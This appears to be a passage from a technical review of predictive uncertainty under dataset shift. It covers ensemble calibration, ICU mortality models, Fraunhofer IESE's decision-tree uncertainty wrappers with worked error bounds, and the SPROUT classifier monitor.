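Disagreement among boosted models was useful here even though their predictions are constant beyond the training range. This is probably because most shifted inputs were unusual combinations of familiar values, like the young patient with high blood pressure in the section on trees. For example, a summer day in a snowy climate can be as warm as a winter day in a mild one. This explanation fits the air-quality result, where trees also did fairly well on inputs inside the familiar range.

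Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, compared the predicted and actual errors of the same boosted models. They sorted the predictions into bins by predicted variance and, for each bin, divided the gap between actual and predicted error by the predicted error. This ratio averaged 3.55 for a single model and 1.08 for the ensemble. If the actual errors were larger in every bin, they averaged about 4.6 times the predicted size for the single model and about twice for the ensemble. The ensemble's estimates were much more realistic but still too small, like those of the neural ensembles in the engineering data.

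### Added noise and hospital records

In *Calibration, architecture, and distribution shift in predictive uncertainty estimation*, Šabanović and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers for tabular data. According to Lawal and colleagues, Šabanović's team added random noise of increasing strength to the features of standard datasets and included split conformal prediction. The classifiers predict class labels, so the study has no interval coverage to compare with the engineering results. Adding noise also tests something different from extrapolation. Noise changes a tree's prediction only when it pushes a feature across a threshold, and moderate noise leaves most inputs near the training data, where constant intervals are rarely a problem.

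Hospital records provide a more realistic test for classifiers. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital from their first 48 hours of data. They measured whether high uncertainty identifies patients unlike those in the training data. They tested single neural networks, dropout, variational inference, three kinds of ensemble and logistic regression, but no trees.

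One test multiplied a randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might. The AUROC for detecting the altered records should have risen towards 1, but for most methods it fell well below 0.5. This means the models were more confident about the altered records than about the real ones.

This seems to conflict with the engineering results, where ensembles gave wider intervals when their errors were larger. The difference is probably that those tasks were regression and these are classification. For example, three networks that extrapolate along straight lines through the origin, with slopes of 1, 2 and 3, predict 10, 20 and 30 at an input of 10, so their disagreement grows with distance. If the same outputs are logits, all three networks give a probability above 0.9999, and the disagreement almost disappears. A classification ensemble is uncertain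 about an extreme input only if its members favour different classes.

Variational inference and anchored ensembles were exceptions in this test and detected the corrupted values. In an anchored ensemble, training pulls each member towards different random weights. However, variational inference predicted deaths poorly, with an AUROC of about 0.63 compared with 0.85 for most of the other methods, and Ulmer and colleagues suspect that its uncertainty came from underfitting. Two models that learn what ordinary records look like, without predicting deaths, also detected the corrupted values.

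Ulmer and colleagues then left whole groups of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or those admitted for planned treatment. No method, including the two models of ordinary records, reliably identified any group as unfamiliar except newborns, whose records differed most from the rest. When emergency patients were left out, the networks detected them barely better than chance and also predicted death less well for them, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.74. A hospital using such a model could treat several of these patients before anyone noticed that its predictions were less accurate.

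## A decision tree that estimates another model's uncertainty

Apart from conformal prediction, the methods in these comparisons offer no guarantee about their stated probabilities. A deep ensemble may estimate a 2% chance of error, but its training doesn't ensure that it is wrong in at most 2% of such cases. Gerber and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, raised this objection. Kläs and Sembach developed an alternative there and presented it in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019).

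An uncertainty wrapper leaves the main model unchanged and requires no knowledge of how that model works. A separate decision tree groups situations by factors that people can understand, such as rain or distance. Each leaf gives an upper bound on the main model's error rate in that group of situations.

### Building a wrapper

The designers distinguish three causes of error. The model may be imperfect even under good conditions, the input may be poor because of fog or a dirty lens, or someone may be using the model outside its intended scope, such as public roads in Germany. The wrapper takes all three into account:

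1. The developers define the scope and list factors that could make an input harder. They also decide how to measure each factor, for example with a rain sensor or a second network that detects rain.
2. They run the main model on labelled examples and record the factors and whether each answer was right.
3. They grow a tree that predicts from the factors whether the model will be right.
4. They send fresh examples, representative of the intended use, down the tree and prune leaves that receive too few.
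5. They count the main model's errors in each leaf and calculate an upper bound on its error rate.
6. In use, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the leaf's bound and adds an allowance for being outside the scope.

The examples must be ones that weren't used to train the tree, because leaf frequencies from its training data are too extreme. Experts can read the finished tree and object to a split that makes no sense.

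The tree estimates uncertainty from these factors alone. Two pedestrians at the same distance in the same weather get the same estimate, even if one is wearing a costume that confuses the detector. An estimate built into the detector can reflect the costume because it is computed from the image.

### The bound in each leaf

Suppose 200 fresh examples reach a leaf and the main model gets all of them right. Its error rate there could still be above zero. If the true rate were u, the chance of seeing no errors would be (1 − u)²⁰⁰. For a bound with 99.9% confidence, we look for the rate at which this chance is only 0.001:

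u = 1 − 0.001^(1/200) = 0.034

The leaf therefore gives an uncertainty of 3.4%, although the model made no errors. When there are errors, the uncertainty is calculated in the same way, using the chance of seeing that many errors or fewer. The observed error rate is 1% in every row of this table.

| Fresh examples in the leaf | Errors | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 5.5% |
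| 1,000 | 10 | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.3% |

A tree with more leaves can distinguish between situations more finely, but each leaf then has fewer examples and a looser bound. A leaf would need about 3,450 examples without a single error to reach a bound of 0.2%.

The confidence level applies to each leaf separately. A tree with eight levels of splits can have 256 leaves. If each leaf's bound independently had a 0.1% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of the 256 was too low would be about 23%.

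### Allowing for use outside the scope

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, combine the error rate within the scope with the probability s of being outside it:

total error probability ≤ u · (1 − s) + s

The formula counts every answer outside the scope as wrong. Kläs and Sembach had made the same assumption because nobody can collect representative examples of everything outside it. With a bound of 3.4% and a 1% chance of being outside the scope, the total is 4.4%.

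In their example, a car must recognise stop signs, and the probability of missing one without a warning must be below 0.2%, with 99.99% confidence. If the car never left its scope, the network would have to miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. But the car could leave its scope by crossing into France, or if Germany redesigned its signs. If the probability of being outside the scope is 0.05%, the upper bound on the miss probability from testing must fall to 0.15%, which allows only about 105 missed signs. If the probability of being outside the scope were above 0.2%, even a perfect test result would not be enough.

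Kläs and colleagues note that testing alone is usually not enough to estimate this probability. The estimate also requires expert judgement and data on how people have used the system, so the total is only as reliable as that judgement. The estimate should rise over time as roads and traffic change.

A simple scope check can use GPS to test whether the car is still in Germany. This would detect the trip to France but not a redesigned sign within Germany. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) applies a more general method, SafeML, to German traffic signs. SafeML tests whether the data seen in operation differ too much from the training data. Because it compares distributions, it needs multiple inputs, so it is better at detecting a lasting change than a single strange image.

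### When the guarantee fails

The bound assumes that the fresh examples are independent draws from the situations the leaf will cover in use. Dataset shift can break this assumption without triggering the scope check. Suppose one leaf covers pedestrians between 15 and 25 metres away, and the detector misses 2% of those closer than 20 metres and 12% of the rest. If 90% of the fresh examples are in the closer group, the leaf's error rate is 3%. If only half of the pedestrians are in that group once the car is in use, the rate rises to 7%, but the scope check doesn't trigger because every pedestrian is still within the intended range.

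A change in how often inputs reach each leaf does not cause this problem. If it rains twice as often, more images reach the leaves for rain, but the error rates in those leaves stay the same as long as the rain is of the same kind.

Even without shift, the bound applies only to the leaf's average. Gillis and Trappenberg make a similar point about conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds on average over all inputs but not necessarily within a subgroup. The wrapper gives a separate guarantee for each leaf, but groups within a leaf can still differ from its average.

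Independence is also hard to achieve with video. Suppose the 200 error-free images in the first example came from 20 drives past a sign, with ten images from each. If the model is always right on all ten images from a drive or wrong on all ten, there are only 20 independent observations, and the bound rises from 3.4% to 29%. The rows from the same jet engine caused a similar problem for conformal prediction.

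### Comparisons with ensembles and conformal prediction

Jöckel and Kläs compared the wrapper with deep ensembles in a 2021 paper, *Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?* According to Gerber and colleagues, the paper tested both methods under less-than-ideal conditions, such as limited training data, and concluded that wrappers are especially helpful there. Jöckel and Kläs also develop the wrapper, so this is not an independent comparison.

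Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues from the same group later compared the wrapper with conformal prediction and a built-in estimate in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (2023). The wrapper was the most reliable at estimating the probability that a single answer is wrong, but the researchers point out that conformal prediction was at a disadvantage because it is designed to produce sets of possible answers. For such sets, a combination of the two methods adapted best to the input and came closest to the stated coverage within subgroups.

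Built-in estimates come without a guarantee, but developers could add one. The wrapper's guarantee comes from counting errors on fresh data, and the same method works for an ensemble. For instance, developers could take all fresh predictions with a confidence above 0.98, count the errors and calculate the same upper bound. The wrapper would still have groups that people can understand, and it can use information the main model never receives, such as the car's position.

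### Smoothing the jumps between leaves

A small change in one factor can move an input to another leaf with a very different bound. If the tree splits at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres might get an uncertainty of 10%, while one at 15.1 metres could get 30%. Both bounds can be correct as averages, but the jump is hard to justify for an individual pedestrian.

Gerber and colleagues tested five replacements for the tree: an ordinary random forest, a fuzzy tree, a soft tree, an ensemble of fuzzy trees and an ensemble of soft trees. Fuzzy and soft trees send an input down several branches at once and average the leaves, with weights that change gradually as the input changes. In a soft tree, the weight of the far branch could be 1 / (1 + exp(15 − d)) at a distance of d metres. The uncertainty would then rise only from 19.5% at 14.9 metres to 20.5% at 15.1 metres.

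A soft tree takes more computation than an ordinary one. An ordinary tree with eight levels needs at most eight tests per input, while a soft tree of the same height may have to combine the outputs of 256 leaves.

The researchers used a driving simulator to create images of pedestrians up to 25 metres from a car and ran YOLOv3, an existing object detector, on the images. They grew the trees on about 1.2 million examples with evenly varied weather. They used about 400,000 examples each for calibration and testing, with weather drawn from ten years of German records. They calibrated the estimates at a confidence level of 99.99%.

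The Brier scores below use only the probability of a wrong answer, so they are half the score summed over both outcomes, right and wrong. The last two columns add up to the Brier score, apart from rounding.

| Method | Brier score | Uncertainty minus resolution | Reliability (calibration error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 |
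| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.162 |
| Ensemble of soft trees | 0.163 | 0.000 | 0.163 |

All five replacements smoothed the estimates, but only the random forest had a better Brier score than the single tree. Gerber and colleagues conclude that the forest separates situations better but is much less reliable and more overconfident, and therefore less attractive for safety.

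The last two columns may exaggerate this difference. The usual method of splitting the Brier score puts inputs with the same estimate into one group. A tree gives only one estimate per leaf, so its groups are large. A soft tree gives almost every input a slightly different estimate, so without binning, nearly every group contains a single input and has an observed error rate of 0 or 1. The resolution then looks almost perfect, and the remaining score counts as calibration error, even if the estimates are well calibrated. The figures for soft trees fit this pattern. If Gerber and colleagues did not bin the estimates, only the total Brier scores can be compared fairly.

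Another drawback of the forest, however one splits the score, is that averaging its trees' bounds gives no bound for images that combine the conditions in different trees' leaves. One tree might place an image in a leaf for short distances with a bound of 2%, and another might place it in a leaf for rain with a bound of 4%. The average is 3%, but the error rate for nearby pedestrians in the rain could be 10%. A single tree's bound applies to a group of images whose errors have been counted.

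### Wrappers for image sequences and blood cells

A car's camera captures the same sign many times as the car approaches. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) uses these repeated images to improve both the model's classification of the sign and the estimate of its uncertainty. The study took sequences of ten German traffic-sign images and added realistic rain, darkness, dirt and other defects. Taking a majority vote over the model's predictions for the images seen so far reduced the average error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%.

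Combining the uncertainties is harder. Multiplying them is correct only if the errors are independent, in which case two images that each have a 10% chance of error have a 1% chance of both being wrong. But a dirty lens affects both images, and multiplication made the estimates badly overconfident. Groß and colleagues instead gave the tree new factors, including the share of earlier answers that agreed with the majority. The Brier score for the majority vote was 0.049 with multiplication and 0.036 with the new tree.

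For 65.9% of the cases, the new wrapper gave an uncertainty of only 0.72%, at 99.9% confidence. On the test data, no leaf's error rate exceeded its estimated uncertainty. However, the researchers built the calibration data from only 392 original sequences, reusing each with 28 combinations of weather and defects. They calculated each leaf's bound from at least 200 images, but these images were far from independent, so the real confidence is probably lower than 99.9%.

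*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the wrapper to small neural networks that identify types of blood cell. Lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, were easy to recognise, with published scores that imply an error rate of about 0.5%. Adding a factor for how densely similar measurements cluster in the sample, along with whether the network had called the cell a lymphocyte, improved the wrapper's Brier score from 0.0031 to 0.0028.

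With such an accurate network, the bounds can be much higher than the actual error rate. The researchers required at least 200 cells per leaf for lymphocytes and used a confidence level of 99%, so even a leaf of the minimum size with no errors has an uncertainty of 2.3%. The 2.3 million calibration cells came from only 33 people, all of them healthy. Cells from a sick patient could look different, a kind of change that a scope check should detect.

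Neither the traffic-sign study nor the blood-cell study included a scope check, because all the data came from within the intended scope. Their results support the leaf estimates on familiar data but provide no evidence that the complete wrapper works when the data shifts. Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* also describes applying the wrapper to an existing component from the automotive engineering company IAV. There appear to be no published independent tests of the wrapper.

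Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florence tested a different kind of wrapper much more widely. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* presents SPROUT, which combines up to nine uncertainty measures to accept or reject each prediction. Some measures use the main model's class probabilities, while others depend on whether additional classifiers agree or whether the input resembles the training data. SPROUT therefore combines built-in and outside estimates, but it gives no upper bound on the error rate.

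Khokhar and colleagues measure the share of errors that the wrapper rejects and the share of its rejections that are errors. In the earlier example based on Henne and colleagues' figures, these shares would be 83% and 43%. Across 35 tabular and image datasets and more than 20 classifiers, SPROUT consistently rejected a significant share of the errors, and sometimes all of them, though it can also reject correct answers.
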